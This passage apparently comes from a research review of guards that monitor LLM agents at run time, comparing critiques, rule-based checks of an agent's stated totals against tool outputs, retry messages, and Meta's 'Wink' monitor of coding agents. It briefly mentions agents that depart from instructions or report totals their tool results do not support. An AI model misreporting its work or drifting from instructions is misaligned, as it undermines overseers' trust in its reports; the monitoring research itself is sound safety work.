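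A generic critique barely helped the agent, and a wrong one was much worse than no critique. The full critique added 23.1 points. Most of that gain came from the direction of the repair, which added 15.6 points by itself, while evidence without a direction added 4.9. Delivering the full critique five turns late lowered the score by 16.9 points. Xu and colleagues had trained this agent to act on critiques, so an ordinary agent might respond less strongly.

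They also ran critics alongside the untrained agent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks. The success rate rose from 50.8% to 57.9% with one critic and to 58.4% with a stronger one. Without a critic, the agent failed about half the tasks, so a guard can help even when failure is far less common than on ALFWorld. Prompting the agent to reflect at regular intervals rescued 6.6% of all tasks and ruined 4.8%. In a separate test on healthy runs, that method called for a correction 71.5% of the time.

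Checking an agent's work against its tool outputs seems to help mainly by protecting good runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses simple programs to recompute an agent's stated total from the tool results it received and confirm that it made every required call. These checks flagged 55 wrong runs out of 120 and none of the correct ones. Dubey designed them by studying failures in these runs, but on 120 new runs they again flagged none of the 64 correct ones. With no false alarms, no correct run is disrupted, so d is zero and any recovery is a gain.

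Dubey then returned each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue with different messages. Retrying with no message recovered 16% of the runs, which serves as the baseline for chance. Telling the agent to check its work again recovered 36%, and naming the failed check recovered 45%. Only naming the failed check was clearly better than chance after correction for multiple comparisons. Giving the agent the actual findings, often including the correct total, recovered 36%, so more detail did not help. Naming the failed check raised overall success from 52% to 73%, though the experiment used small local models and simulated tools.

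A guard that waits for a fault also intervenes where p is high, because most runs that have already failed a check will fail without help, and it leaves runs that haven't failed one alone. The Monitor's supervisor likewise waits for an error, and every task in its testbed offers another way to get the data if a source fails. However, Kaynar and colleagues report its results only for runs with a planned fault. Their trial also included 90 fault-free runs per agent, which could have shown how often the Monitor ruins a run when the tools work correctly.

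The largest trial in everyday use has a similar gap. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at Meta that watches coding agents, names the misbehaviour it detects, such as a loop or a departure from instructions, and suggests what to do instead. In a 15-day comparison on live traffic, the guard significantly reduced failed tool calls, token use and how often engineers had to step in. A language model judged that agents recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 conversations in which the guard intervened once. An agent counted as recovered if the misbehaviour stopped and it made progress over the next 15 steps, even if it didn't finish the task correctly. Some of these agents would have recovered unaided, so the figure can't serve as r in the rule.
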